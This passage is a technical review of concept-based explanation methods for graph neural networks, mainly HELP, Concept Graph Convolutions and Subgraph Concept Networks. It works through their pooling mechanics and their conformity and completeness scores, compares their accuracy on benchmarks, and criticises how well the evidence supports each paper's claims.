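Jürß and colleagues instead merge centres that lie close together, assuming that an unnecessary split produces two nearby centres. They set the threshold as a percentage of the distance between the two farthest centres, because the scale of the embeddings changes a lot during training. With centres at 0, 1 and 10 and a threshold of 20%, any two centres less than 2 apart merge, so 0 and 1 become one group. If training doubles all the values, the threshold also doubles and the same centres merge. If A is close enough to B to merge, and B to C, all three merge, even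 if A and C are too far apart to merge directly.

This rule can't remove the problem entirely, because the threshold depends on which concepts are present. If a batch has no nodes near 10, the farthest centres are only about 1 apart and the threshold falls to about 0.2. The centres at 0 and 1 then stay separate, although they merge in other batches.

Clustering the whole training set was only slightly more accurate than the batch version, at 78.7% against 77.0% on Mutagenicity and 86.2% against 85.0% on BBBP. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also slightly favours whole-set clustering, because the researchers tested every version with groups formed from the whole training set.

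### Training the groups

Training adjusts a network's weights by following the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to very small changes. HELP has gradients from input to output because each merged node is an average of embeddings, but these are computed with the grouping held fixed. In the first round of the example, the centres of the two groups are 11 and 2, so the boundary between them is at 6.5. If training moved the carbons of dinitroethane from 4 to 5, the gradient would reflect the effect. If it moved them past 6.5, all eight atoms would merge into one piece, and the gradient at 4 doesn't show whether that would reduce the loss.

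As an alternative, the researchers added small random changes to the embeddings, ran the rest of the network on each version, and fitted a flat surface to the results, using its slope in place of the gradient. Suppose the loss is 0 below the boundary and 1 above it. The exact slope at 6 is zero, but samples at 5 and 7 give losses of 0 and 1, and the line through them has a slope of 0.5. The training procedure can use this slope to move toward the side with the lower loss.

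With ten samples, each pass through the data took about 9.5 times as long, and the results hardly changed, with accuracy of 78.0% on Mutagenicity and 84.6% on BBBP. Jürß and colleagues take this as confirmation that embeddings form meaningful clusters without being trained to, as the GCExplainer work had found. They may be right, but a batch of 64 molecules with 30 atoms each and 32 numbers per atom has about 61,000 adjustable values, and ten samples give only a very rough estimate of the slope across that many values. The researchers also couldn't search extensively for better settings, so the experiment doesn't rule out that training the clusters directly would help.

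### One ring or two

A graph made of two separate triangles and a graph made of a single hexagon each have six identical nodes, and every node has exactly two neighbours. If all nodes start at 1 and add their neighbours' values to their own, every node in both graphs has the value 3 after one layer and 9 after two, so both totals are 54. More layers don't help tell the graphs apart, because at each layer every node in both graphs receives the same messages. The Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart, fails on this pair for the same reason, and ordinary message passing can't distinguish any graphs that the test can't.

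HELP puts all these nodes in the same group because they have the same value. It then merges connected nodes, which leaves two nodes for the triangles and one for the hexagon. The totals are now 18 and 9, so the classifier can give the graphs different labels. Merging in effect counts the graph's separate parts, which message passing can't do here.

To test this, the researchers generated graphs with 6 to 40 nodes, each made of either one ring or two. HELP classified all of them correctly. ASAP scored 93.9%. An ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN) and DiffPool both scored 53.5%, the same as always guessing the more common answer.

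*Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Pooling-Induced Substructures* (Sbicego, Dong and Thanou, 2026) explains that pooling methods that assign nodes using only their learned embeddings can at best preserve the distinctions that message passing makes, whereas methods that group nodes by the graph's structure can make further distinctions. HELP's k-means step uses only embeddings, but its search for connected nodes uses the edges, and this search separates the two graphs.

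HELP cannot always distinguish graphs that its message-passing layers could distinguish alone, although Jürß and colleagues state that it can. For example, the summing network gives totals of 27 for a triangle and 54 for a hexagon, so it can separate them. HELP merges each ring into a single node and averages the values, which gives 9 in both cases. After this step the two graphs are identical, so if hydrogens are ignored, HELP would have to make the same prediction for cyclopropane, a ring of three carbons, and cyclohexane, a ring of six. *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives conditions under which a pooling layer preserves the expressive power of the layers before it, but averaging over pieces of different sizes can lose it.

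An explanation that draws the merged pieces would show a triangle for one molecule and a hexagon for the other, although the later layers receive no information about the difference. Sbicego and colleagues criticise pooling methods generally for discarding the structure inside each cluster. In their tests on artificial graphs, passing messages within each cluster before merging it often improved accuracy, and keeping the clusters as separate subgraphs throughout the network worked best.

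### Counting the shapes in a concept

Jürß and colleagues judge how easy a concept is to understand by its **conformity**, the share of its subgraphs that remains after discarding rare shapes. Let $o_c$ be the number of subgraphs in concept $c$, and let $o_c^{(j)}$ be the number with shape $j$. With a threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{conf}(c)=\frac{1}{o_c}\sum_j o_c^{(j)}\,\mathbb{1}\big[o_c^{(j)}\ge t\,o_c\big].$$

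The bracketed term is 1 if the shape makes up at least a fraction $t$ of the concept's subgraphs and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $t$ to 10%. Suppose a concept contains 100 subgraphs in four shapes, which occur 60, 30, 6 and 4 times. The first two shapes pass the threshold and the other two count as noise, so conformity is (60 + 30)/100 = 90%. The score for a merging step is the average conformity of its non-empty concepts.

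Conformity avoids some problems with purity, an older score based on the number of edits needed to turn one drawing into another. A single edit can turn one functional group into another with a very different effect, while several edits may only add atoms that don't matter. Purity also ignores atom types, so a row of three carbons counts as the same shape as a nitro group. Finally, it assumes that each concept should have one shape. The exact length of a carbon chain hardly matters for many molecular properties, so one concept could reasonably include chains of several lengths.

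Because of the threshold, the score can change abruptly. A concept with ten equally common shapes scores 100%, because each makes up exactly 10%, but one with eleven scores 0%, because each makes up only 9.1%. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that a person will find a single pattern in the concept. A concept split evenly between the centres of houses and parts of pentagons would also score 100%.

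After the second merging step, the comparison uses first-step concepts instead of atom types. Two pieces count as the same shape if they contain the same concepts in the same arrangement, even if their atoms differ. The second-step scores are therefore higher than they would be in an atom-by-atom comparison.

Computing the score requires checking whether two subgraphs have the same shape, and no known algorithm always does this quickly. The researchers sorted the subgraphs by a fast approximate code and ran an exact check only when two codes matched. This still takes less computation than counting edits, but for Reddit-Binary they could use only half the test set. *Subgraph Concept Networks*, which shares two authors with the HELP paper, dropped purity in 2026 because edit distances became infeasible to compute for its larger subgraphs.

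### HELP against GCExplainer and DiffPool

The researchers compared networks of the same general design, with and without pooling, over three training runs. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with standard deviations:

| Dataset | HELP | DiffPool | ASAP | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial hierarchical graphs | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 96.9 ± 4.8 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.0 ± 2.3 | 78.7 ± 0.6 | 76.2 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 0.7 |
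| BBBP | 85.0 ± 1.6 | 82.0 ± 5.6 | 85.2 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 3.1 |
| Reddit-Binary | 88.7 ± 2.2 | 93.9 ± 0.7 | Out of memory | 89.1 ± 0.9 |

On two of the three real datasets, HELP's accuracy trails another method's by more than HELP's standard deviation. It is 3.5 points behind the plain GCN on Mutagenicity, or about 15 of the 434 test molecules, and 5.2 points behind DiffPool on Reddit-Binary. The paper's claim that HELP's accuracy "almost always" lies within one standard deviation of the best method is therefore generous. With only three runs the uncertainty is large, but the results are consistent with a modest loss of accuracy on some tasks.

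The researchers found the GCN's concepts by applying GCExplainer to its last layer. DiffPool doesn't produce concepts, so they defined a node's concept as the merged node to which DiffPool assigned it most strongly. They computed the completeness scores with a decision tree that receives the count of each concept in the graph, much as in the later work of Magister and Liò.

| Dataset | Score (%) | HELP, first merging | HELP, second merging | DiffPool, first merging | GCExplainer |
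|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial hierarchical graphs | Completeness | 100.0 | 99.5 | 27.0 | 100.0 |
| | Conformity | 99.8 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Mutagenicity | Completeness | 73.7 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 77.5 |
| | Conformity | 83.6 | 63.5 | 42.9 | 16.5 |
| BBBP | Completeness | 80.8 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 86.0 |
| | Conformity | 84.8 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

HELP has far higher conformity than GCExplainer and somewhat lower completeness. The paper initially says that HELP outperforms both baselines on both scores, but these numbers don't support that for completeness. It later attributes GCExplainer's advantage to the choice of layer, since GCExplainer's concepts come after six layers and HELP's first concepts after two. This explanation is weak because HELP's completeness is even lower on both molecular datasets after the second merging, which follows four layers. The researchers note that merging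 leaves fewer nodes, so each concept has to carry more information for completeness to stay the same.

On the one-ring-or-two dataset, completeness does rise, from 52.3% after the first merging to 100% after the second. The first score is no better than guessing, which suggests that the decision tree received the number of nodes that entered each merging step. That number is the size of the graph before the first merging, but one or two before the second, which is enough to identify the class. If this is how the score works, HELP's first-step completeness misses anything that depends on counting merged pieces, such as whether a molecule has one nitro group or two.

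DiffPool is a weak baseline here because it wasn't designed to produce concepts. After its second merging, its conformity is 100% on every real dataset, but its completeness on Mutagenicity stays at 53.6%. Its merged graphs all look alike (a fixed number of nodes, all connected), so its concepts are perfectly regular but almost useless. The researchers rightly say that conformity and completeness should only be read together.

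There is little evidence outside the original paper on how HELP compares with other methods. *Subgraph Concept Networks* lists HELP among its inspirations but leaves it out of the experiments on the grounds that it is a pooling method rather than a full architecture.

### What the atom types predict by themselves

On BBBP, a decision tree that receives only a count of each molecule's atom types is 79.4% accurate, a measure called **feature completeness**. Jürß and colleagues conclude that the atoms alone largely determine the outcome. But 1,560 of the dataset's 2,039 molecules cross the blood-brain barrier (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026, *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*), so always guessing "crosses" is right about 76.5% of the time. The atom types add only about three percentage points to that.

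Compared with guessing, HELP's first concepts add 4.3 percentage points, its second concepts 1.8, GCExplainer's concepts 9.5 and DiffPool's 0.6. These figures are approximate because the share of each class in the test sets may differ slightly from its share in the whole dataset. By this measure, GCExplainer's concepts contain about twice as much usable information about the label as HELP's first concepts, although their scores of 86.0% and 80.8% look close.

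Overall scores can also hide failure on the rarer class. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov tested a method that gives each molecule a set of possible labels, meant to include the true one 90% of the time. On BBBP it met the target overall but included the true label for only 64.8% of the molecules that don't cross the barrier. A completeness score for each class would show whether HELP's concepts have the same weakness.

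The atom types also serve as a baseline for conformity. If "carbon", "oxygen" and so on are the concepts, and each drawing is a single atom, every concept has exactly one shape and conformity is 100%. On BBBP, these trivial concepts have a completeness of 79.4%. HELP's first merging has a conformity of 84.8% and a completeness of 80.8%, which is a lead in completeness of about three of the 204 test molecules. The lead is much larger on Mutagenicity, where HELP's first concepts score 73.7% for completeness and the atom types 62.1%.

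### Are the concepts easier to understand?

Jürß and colleagues claim that HELP's concepts are significantly easier to understand than those of earlier work, and their drawings give this claim some support. On Mutagenicity, one first-step concept corresponds to the nitro group and another to aromatic rings, the two patterns that chemists most expect. Others correspond to hydroxy groups and hydrogen atoms. On BBBP, the concepts include aromatic rings, oxygen atoms, nitrogen atoms and the carbons near them. On Reddit-Binary, some concepts are stars with one central user and others are tree-like discussions.

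However, the researchers named these concepts themselves, knowing what to look for. They also simplified the charts for the two molecular datasets. If a shape covered no more than 500 nodes, they could count it as a more common shape it contained. For instance, a functional group with one extra carbon could count as the functional group alone. This is a sensible way to make a chart readable, but the raw concepts are more varied.

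The numerical evidence for HELP is its conformity scores, and most of its advantage on them comes from what the drawings include. HELP normally draws only the merged nodes. When its drawings show whole neighbourhoods, as GCExplainer's do, its second-step concepts have no clear lead. They score 23.3% against GCExplainer's 16.5% on Mutagenicity and 7.5% against 5.8% on BBBP, but GCExplainer's standard deviations are 10.1 and 6.0. HELP's first-step concepts still lead, but they come after only two layers, so their neighbourhoods are smaller.

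The researchers reply that the drawing is part of the definition of a concept. This is a fair point, because HELP merges exactly the nodes it draws, while GCExplainer has no comparable way to determine which neighbours belong to a concept. But fixing crowded drawings may not require a new kind of network. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024), which extends concept explanations to graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes, also found that whole neighbourhoods obscured the important part, and simplified the drawings to bring out a planted house. A more informative comparison would draw GCExplainer's groups as connected pieces too. The HELP paper doesn't include one, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from merging inside the network.

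Conformity can also be low when a concept is exactly right. On the one-ring-or-two dataset, HELP classified every graph correctly, but its conformity was 0%. Its single concept contained rings of many sizes, none common enough to reach 10%. That concept is best described as "a ring of any size", which most people would understand at once. GCExplainer scored 74.4% on the same dataset, even though the network it was explaining was no more accurate than chance. Its score was probably high because the area around a node in any large ring looks like the same short row of nodes.

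The near-perfect scores on the artificial hierarchical graphs come from a dataset that suits the method. Each graph is a large motif, such as a house, whose nodes are themselves small motifs, such as triangles. Nodes of a special colour separate the small motifs. Jürß and colleagues explain that without these separators, neighbouring motifs in the same group would merge, making the concepts harder to interpret. Real molecules have no separators. The two rings of naphthalene share a bond, so if their carbons fall into the same group, HELP merges them into one piece of ten atoms and no longer shows that there were two rings, which a chemist would want to know.

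It also isn't clear that molecules have the kind of hierarchy that repeated merging can exploit. Sbicego and colleagues fitted a statistical model of nested communities to several benchmarks. In two molecular datasets, ZINC and NCI1, almost every graph came out as a single block with no further levels, while larger Reddit datasets had many blocks and often several levels. They didn't report results for Mutagenicity or BBBP. Their model detects patterns in how densely nodes connect, and a nitro group stands out mainly by its atom types, so the test may miss the hierarchy chemists have in mind. Still, the results give a reason to expect HELP's second merging to be more useful on social networks than on small molecules.

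No one outside the research team judged the concepts. The paper calls human understanding "highly subjective" and uses conformity and completeness as substitutes for it. A direct test could be quick, since the survey for *GnnXemplar* took each participant 7 to 10 minutes. *GraphXAIN* compared two kinds of explanation separately and together, and the same design would fit HELP, whose charts show each merged piece in solid colour over its faded neighbourhood. Participants could see the piece, the neighbourhood or both, and then say which of several new molecules contain the same concept.

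## Tracking concepts through every layer and up to the whole graph

HELP lets a reader trace how atoms merge into pieces, but between merging steps it uses ordinary message-passing layers, which are as hard to interpret as ever. Two designs from April 2026 go further. The Concept Graph Convolution (CGC) gives every node a concept after each layer and passes it to the next layer. The Subgraph Concept Network (SCN) builds concepts for subgraphs and the whole graph from node concepts.

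### A layer with concepts as input and output

Magister and Liò keep two vectors for each node. The entries of the usual embedding $u_i$ can take any value. The concept vector $q_i$ comes from the softmax and division that Concept Graph Networks apply after their last layer, and rounding its entries gives the node's code.

Each layer has three steps:

1. Multiply both lists by the same learned matrix $W$ and mix the results: $h_i=(1-\eta)\,u_iW+\eta\,q_iW$.
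2. Give each edge a weight that mixes structure and attention: $w_{ij}=(1-\gamma)\,\dfrac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}+\gamma\,\alpha_{ij}$.
3. For each node, add up the weighted values $h$ of its neighbours and itself, add a learned constant, and turn the total into a new concept vector with the softmax and division.

The structural weight in step 2 is the standard GCN weight, where $d_i$ counts the node's neighbours plus the node itself. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is a learned function of the two nodes' concept vectors. Training sets $\eta$ and $\gamma$ separately for each layer. If $\gamma$ is near 0, the layer behaves much like a GCN, and if $\gamma$ is near 1, the concepts determine each neighbour's weight.

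The pure variant drops the embedding $u_i$ and passes on only concept vectors. Magister and Liò consider it more interpretable, because the full version can send information through embeddings that no concept describes.

Magister and Liò wanted the network to rely on concepts and attention, so they added a penalty for moving $\eta$ or $\gamma$ away from 0.8. But on four of the five node-classification datasets, $\gamma$ stayed below 0.4 in most layers of the full version, and $\eta$ was below 0.5 on four of the five. Structure and ordinary embeddings were evidently more useful to these networks than Magister and Liò had hoped. In the full version, $\gamma$ generally rose with depth, which they take as a sign that concepts become more meaningful in later layers.

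$\eta$ is a poor measure of how much the concepts matter, because embedding entries can exceed 1 and concept entries can't. If $\eta$ is 0.5, an embedding value of 5 contributes 2.5 to the mixture and a concept value of 1 contributes 0.5, so the concept supplies a sixth of the total, not half. A high $\eta$ can also come from the penalty alone. Magister and Liò suspect this happened on Grid-House, where $\eta$ was unusually high although the network had hardly learned the task.

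### Accuracy, and completeness at each depth

On BA-Shapes, networks built from CGC layers were 98.86% accurate, compared with 96.86% for a GCN. These selected results are percentages averaged over five training runs, and completeness is measured at the last layer.

| Dataset | CGC accuracy | Pure CGC accuracy | GCN accuracy | CGC completeness | Pure CGC completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 84.6 |
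| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 74.2 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 |
| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 84.5 | 80.9 |

The GCN did better than CGC on three of the nine artificial datasets: BA-Community, Grid-House and, by a tenth of a point, House-Colour. The paper's text claims that CGC beats the GCN on all nine.

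The GCN was also a weak baseline. Magister and Liò had added the concept softmax to it so that they could compare concepts, and they used the same training settings for every model. Their GCN reached 73% accuracy on Reddit-Binary, while Jürß and colleagues' plain GCN reached 89%. On BA-Community, the ordinary network in the GCExplainer experiments was at least 95% accurate, about 12 points higher than even the pure CGC. The results show that CGC layers can learn most of these tasks, but they don't establish that networks can use concepts without losing accuracy.

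In Grid-House, a graph is positive if it contains a grid or a house but not both, so detecting one motif isn't enough to determine the label. All the models in this comparison did badly. The task is learnable, since a Concept Graph Network with the same number of layers and training epochs reached 80.4% in the SCN experiments. Magister and Liò don't explain the failure.

Completeness rose from layer to layer on the node-classification datasets. On BA-Shapes, the pure version's score went from about 78% in the second layer to 84.6% in the last. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, completeness didn't rise much and even fell slightly. GCExplainer's scores for the layers of an ordinary network also rose on BA-Shapes, so the rise is not specific to this design.

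The pure version passes on only concept vectors and reaches 98.7% accuracy, but its codes predict the label with only 84.6% accuracy. As in Concept Graph Networks, the missing information is probably in the fractions that rounding removes.

Magister and Liò also trained BA-Shapes networks with different numbers of layers. Accuracy was highest with five layers and completeness with three, but the three-layer network was only about half a point less accurate than the five-layer one. They suggest that shallower networks may offer the best trade-off between accuracy and completeness.

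In another experiment, a Tree-Cycles network's first-layer completeness collapsed after about 1,500 epochs (passes through the data), while accuracy kept improving. Magister and Liò interpret this as a loss of interpretability and recommend stopping training earlier. But a layer can be useful without predicting the label by itself, as in the exclusive-or example, so the collapse doesn't show that the first layer had become less useful to the rest of the network.

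### What appears in one layer and not in the next

The best argument for looking at every layer comes from the Mutagenicity dataset, where Magister and Liò found a concept for the nitro group (NO₂) in the second layer of a three-layer CGC network but not in the third. Looking only at the last layer would have missed the pattern most strongly associated with mutagenicity. They suggest that the third layer takes in more of the molecule, which obscures such a small group.

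The drawings may contribute to this. They show all nodes within two steps for a second-layer concept and three steps for a third-layer one, so a nitro group would stand out less in the third-layer drawing even if the network still represented it in the same way. Comparing the codes of the same nitrogen atoms in both layers would help separate these explanations. The finding is also a single observation from selected drawings, and nobody checked whether the third layer used the nitro concept.

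In a second example, from the STARS dataset, one first-layer concept contained nodes with exactly two neighbours. In the second layer, some of these nodes formed a concept whose members all connected to the same two stars. Last-layer methods can't show this kind of development. However, the examples of the second-layer concept all came from one graph.

### One node and its three neighbours

Magister and Liò also show how one concept arises from the layer before it. Their example is a node at the bottom of a house in BA-Shapes, in the second layer of a pure CGC network. The node has two neighbours in the house and one in the base graph. The attention weights are 0.48 and 0.34 for the house neighbours and 0.18 for the base-graph neighbour, so the network seems to have picked out the house.

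However, $\gamma$ in this layer is only 0.10, so attention makes up a small part of each edge weight. The table gives estimates of the full weights, based on the assumptions that the house has no extra random edges, that the base-graph node has 15 neighbours, and that the weight of 0.48 belongs to the other bottom node.

| Neighbour | Structural weight | Attention | Final weight | Final weight if attention were equal |
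|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other bottom node | 0.289 | 0.48 | 0.308 | 0.293 |
| Middle node | 0.250 | 0.34 | 0.259 | 0.258 |
| Base-graph node | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.131 | 0.146 |

For the bottom node of the house, the final weight is $0.9\times0.289+0.1\times0.48=0.308$. Giving all three neighbours equal attention would change no weight by more than about 0.015. The house nodes would still have higher weights than the base-graph node, because they have fewer neighbours and the GCN formula gives such nodes more weight. Magister and Liò advise caution with these attention scores because $\gamma$ is so low.

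All three neighbours also have the same code. Magister and Liò regard this as a mistake for the base-graph node, which should have a different concept from the others. If the concept vectors had been identical, the attention formula would have given each neighbour a weight of one third, so the unequal weights mean that the vectors differed in their fractions. The code leaves those fractions out, so a reader can't tell from it why two of the neighbours got more weight.

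The display works better for a rooftop node in BA-Community. Its two neighbours, the middle nodes of the house, receive attention of 0.55 and 0.45. The one with 0.45 is connected to the base graph, and its code differs from the other's in the last entry, so the reader can at least see that the network represented the two neighbours differently.

Researchers dispute whether attention explains a prediction at all. Magister and Liò cite Jain and Wallace, who found that different attention weights can lead to the same prediction in language tasks. A simple check for the BA-Shapes node would be to make its attention weights equal and rerun the rest of the network.

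### From nodes to subgraphs to the whole graph

CGC produces concepts for nodes only. To classify a molecule, a network still has to combine them, and averaging blurs the codes. *Subgraph Concept Networks*, which shares two authors with the CGC paper, presents a design that replaces the average over the whole graph. It works as follows:

1. Ordinary message-passing layers and the concept softmax give each node a concept vector.
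2. Another layer divides each node's membership among $K$ subgraphs. An atom might belong 90% to one subgraph and 10% to another.
3. A separate set of message-passing layers for each subgraph processes the graph again, with node values scaled by membership and edges weakened where the two ends belong to different subgraphs. Each node then gets a new concept vector for that subgraph.
4. An average weighted by membership gives each subgraph one embedding, which becomes the subgraph's concept.
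5. A small neural network gives each subgraph an importance score between 0 and 1.
6. The $K$ scores, after one more softmax and division, form the graph's concept. A simple final layer predicts the label from it.

The prediction therefore passes through very few numbers, two for the Grid dataset and ten for Mutagenicity.

The final layer receives the scores in a fixed order, so each position has to mean the same thing in every graph. If the grid were subgraph 1 in one graph and subgraph 2 in the next, the final layer couldn't use the scores. One training penalty pushes similar nodes toward the same position, and others keep subgraphs connected, make memberships clear-cut and stop one subgraph from absorbing all the nodes.

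These penalties only partly succeed on real data. On Mutagenicity, 73% of atoms went to the position most common for their concept, and on Reddit-Binary the figure was 67%. So "subgraph 4" may not be the same kind of pattern in two molecules.

SCN displays the whole graph, coloured by each node's membership in a subgraph, which avoids having to choose how many steps to draw. On Grid, one subgraph clearly contains the planted grid.

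The largest gain in accuracy was on Grid-House, where SCN reached 89.5%. A Concept Graph Network that averages its nodes reached 80.4%, and adding DiffPool lowered its accuracy to 50%. But the prototype method GIP, described below, classified every graph correctly. On Mutagenicity, SCN reached 80.5%, the averaging network 78.8% and GIP 78.4%.

The researchers show one Grid-House graph that contains both motifs. SCN put the grid and the house in the same subgraph, which scored 0.76. The other three subgraphs covered the base graph and scored between 0.55 and 0.74. The label depends on whether both motifs are present, so the network has to combine the two facts somewhere. Because both motifs are in one subgraph, the network may well combine them before or while it calculates that subgraph's score, where the reader can't see it.

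### What the importance scores carry

The researchers measured the completeness of the subgraph concepts by giving a decision tree one subgraph's concept at a time, then the joined concepts of all subgraphs, and then the joined concepts with their importance scores.

| Dataset | One concept (%) | Joined concepts (%) | Joined concepts and scores (%) | Network's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
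| Grid | 55.9 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
| Grid-House | 52.0 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 89.5 |
| STARS | 55.2 | 76.5 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| House-Colour | 48.0 | 50.4 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Mutagenicity | 56.6 | 56.6 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Reddit-Binary | 56.8 | 59.4 | 88.6 | 91.2 |

(The paper's text gives 97.6% as the result for Grid-House, but its table lists that figure under Grid.)

On House-Colour, a blue house makes a graph positive and a green house makes it negative. The joined subgraph concepts predict this label no better than chance, and adding the scores raises the result to 98.3%. The paper presents the combined figure as evidence that SCN discovers a complete set of subgraph concepts. A more natural inference is that much of the label information is in the scores rather than the concepts.

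The scores must contain the label information, because the network predicts from them alone. Surprisingly, the concepts meant to explain those scores contain very little of it. Rounding may again be one reason. Suppose the subgraph with a blue house has the concept vector [0.9, 1] and the one with a green house has [0.6, 1]. Both round to the code [1, 1], but a small neural network could easily turn the original vectors into scores of 0.95 and 0.05.

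In that case "importance" would be a misleading name. The researchers show a House-Colour graph in which the green house determines the label but has the lowest score, 0.03. They explain that training doesn't require important subgraphs to have high scores, so the network may use values near 0 for the most important ones. Another reading is that the score encodes the class, low for green and high for blue, much as a self-explainable GNN can encode the label in its choice of subgraph. Comparing the scores of blue and green houses across the test set would show which reading is right.

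Something similar may be happening on Reddit-Binary. In the example shown, the sparsely connected parts of a thread scored higher than the star-shaped parts. The researchers link this to the class numbering, since class 1 stands for discussions.

The graph's own concept loses some of this information. The softmax and division turn an entry into 0 only if its score is more than 0.69 below the highest one (assuming each graph uses its own largest value). The four scores in the Grid-House example are all within 0.21 of each other, so that graph would have the code [1, 1, 1, 1], as would any other graph with scores this close. This may help explain why completeness on Grid-House is 69.8% for graph concepts, compared with 82.3% when the tree also receives the scores themselves.

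### Prototypes and trees of simplified graphs

GIP, from *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs* (2024), also simplifies a graph in stages. It clusters the nodes to form a smaller graph, then compares that graph with learned prototypes for each class. Its explanation covers how the clusters connect across the whole graph, whereas most subgraph methods focus on one local part.

In the SCN experiments, GIP was accurate, but its prototypes were hard to interpret. It classified every graph in Grid correctly, and a decision tree given only its prototype similarity scores was right 99.8% of the time. Yet none of the prototypes displayed contained a recognisable grid, even though the classes differ only in whether a grid is present. The researchers caution that they chose GIP's settings to match SCN's, which may have put GIP at a disadvantage. On House-Colour, house shapes appeared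 in the prototypes for both classes, which is unsurprising because the classes differ in colour and GIP's prototypes don't show colours. The researchers had to add the colours by majority vote.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From GNNs to Trees*, object that GIP shows only one level of detail. They point out that proteins have relevant structure in their functional groups, their amino acids and the molecule as a whole. Their method, TIF, merges nodes repeatedly, as DiffPool does. At each stage, it makes several slightly different versions of the smaller graph by adding learned changes to the assignment matrix, and a small neural network called a router selects one. With four versions per stage and three stages, there are $4^3=64$ possible end points. The explanation is the path the routers selected, a series of increasingly simple graphs.

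A reader can see which simplified graphs led to the prediction, but not why each router selected one version over another. It's also unclear how much the versions differ. Yang and colleagues describe one training term as promoting variety, but in the published formula this term grows as the versions move apart. Since training minimises the total loss, the term would make the versions more alike unless its coefficient is negative.

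TIF was 94.4% accurate on MUTAG, against 91.2% for GIP. It was the most accurate method tested on MultipleCycle, an artificial dataset that Yang and colleagues built to illustrate their explanations. Its accuracy there was only 69.0%, so nearly a third of the paths end in a wrong prediction.

### Describing single neurons, and doing without message passing

Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, studied individual neurons in ordinary trained networks. A neuron here is one entry of the embedding, such as the 50th number that a layer stores for every atom. For each neuron, they searched for a logical formula that is true of the nodes where the neuron is active. The formulas joined simple statements, such as "is carbon" or "is next to oxygen", with "and", "or" and "not".

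A formula's score is the product of two fractions. Suppose a neuron is active on four atoms, with values of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the formula is true of the first three and of one other atom. Of the five atoms where the neuron is active or the formula is true, three meet both conditions, which gives 3/5 = 0.6. The formula also covers 8 of the 10 units of activation, or 0.8. The score is $0.6\times0.8=0.48$. The researchers average these scores over all graphs.

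A network trained on MUTAG had neurons for carbon rings and for nitro groups, and the best nitro neuron scored 0.93. But the neurons that mattered most to predictions typically scored around 0.5, so their best-matching formulas fit them only loosely.

These explanations come almost entirely from the last message-passing layer. In the one exception, the researchers searched for formulas after every layer of ten-layer networks trained on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary. Average scores fell with depth. The researchers suggest a link with oversmoothing, which probably also made these networks less accurate than shallower ones.

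The vocabulary may also explain the falling score. According to the appendix of the 2022 preprint, the building blocks describe a node, its neighbours and at most its neighbours' neighbours. A neuron in the tenth layer can depend on atoms ten steps away, and no formula made from these building blocks can express that. The falling score may mean that deeper neurons are harder to understand, or only that they need longer descriptions.

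This complicates the comparison with CGC, where completeness rose with depth on several tasks. The two results are compatible because completeness measures how well concepts predict the label, while the neuron score measures how well a short formula describes them. Later layers can easily score higher on completeness and lower on the neuron score.

SYMGraph, from *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), avoids the need to trace message passing by removing it. According to Magister and Liò, it instead uses structural hashing, which assigns a discrete code to each local structure, and an aggregation step based on nodes' roles in the graph. The final classifier can be a decision tree or a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. On four benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 73% to 87% with the tree and from 79% to 90% with the forest. A person can follow one small tree but hardly a whole forest,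 so the more accurate version is less readable.

*Beyond Message Passing* reports that the forest version outperformed GIN on every dataset, and takes this as evidence that the method detects patterns ordinary message passing can't. Higher accuracy alone is weak evidence for that, since a forest can outperform a neural network on a small dataset even when both use the same information. A more direct test would use graphs that message passing provably can't tell apart, like the rings used to test HELP.

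The methods make different parts of the computation visible:

| Method | What a reader can follow | What remains hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| HELP | Which nodes merge into which pieces | The layers between merging steps |
| CGC | Each node's concept after every layer, and the weight of each neighbour | Fractions lost in rounding and, in the full version, the embeddings |
| SCN | Node and subgraph concepts, and one score per subgraph | How a subgraph's concept leads to its score |
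| GIP | Which prototypes a compressed graph resembles | Node features such as colour |
| Neuron analysis | A formula for each neuron, mostly in the last layer | How one layer's neurons produce the next layer's |
| TIF | The chosen series of simplified graphs | Why the routers chose it |
| SYMGraph | The rules of a decision tree | The combined votes of a forest |

CGC comes closest to showing how one layer's concepts lead to the next layer's. HELP or SCN is a better fit for a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule the network treated as units.

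### Who has tested whether the concepts are faithful

A detailed display can still misdescribe the network. The direct test is to change a concept inside a trained network, run the remaining layers and check whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. The papers on HELP, CGC and SCN don't report such a test, even in their appendices.

Jürß and colleagues add random changes to embeddings only to estimate gradients during training. They evaluate HELP's explanations with completeness, conformity and their own inspection of the drawings. Magister and Liò use completeness, inspection and the learned values of $\gamma$ and $\eta$. Their comparison of CGC with a GCN is closer to an experiment on the role of attention, but the networks were trained separately and may have learned different solutions. *Subgraph Concept Networks* adds measures of how clearly and consistently nodes belong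 to subgraphs. None of these measures would detect a concept that the later layers don't use.

The omission is notable because the earlier Concept Graph Networks included interventions on concepts. Both 2026 designs would allow these interventions at more places in the network.

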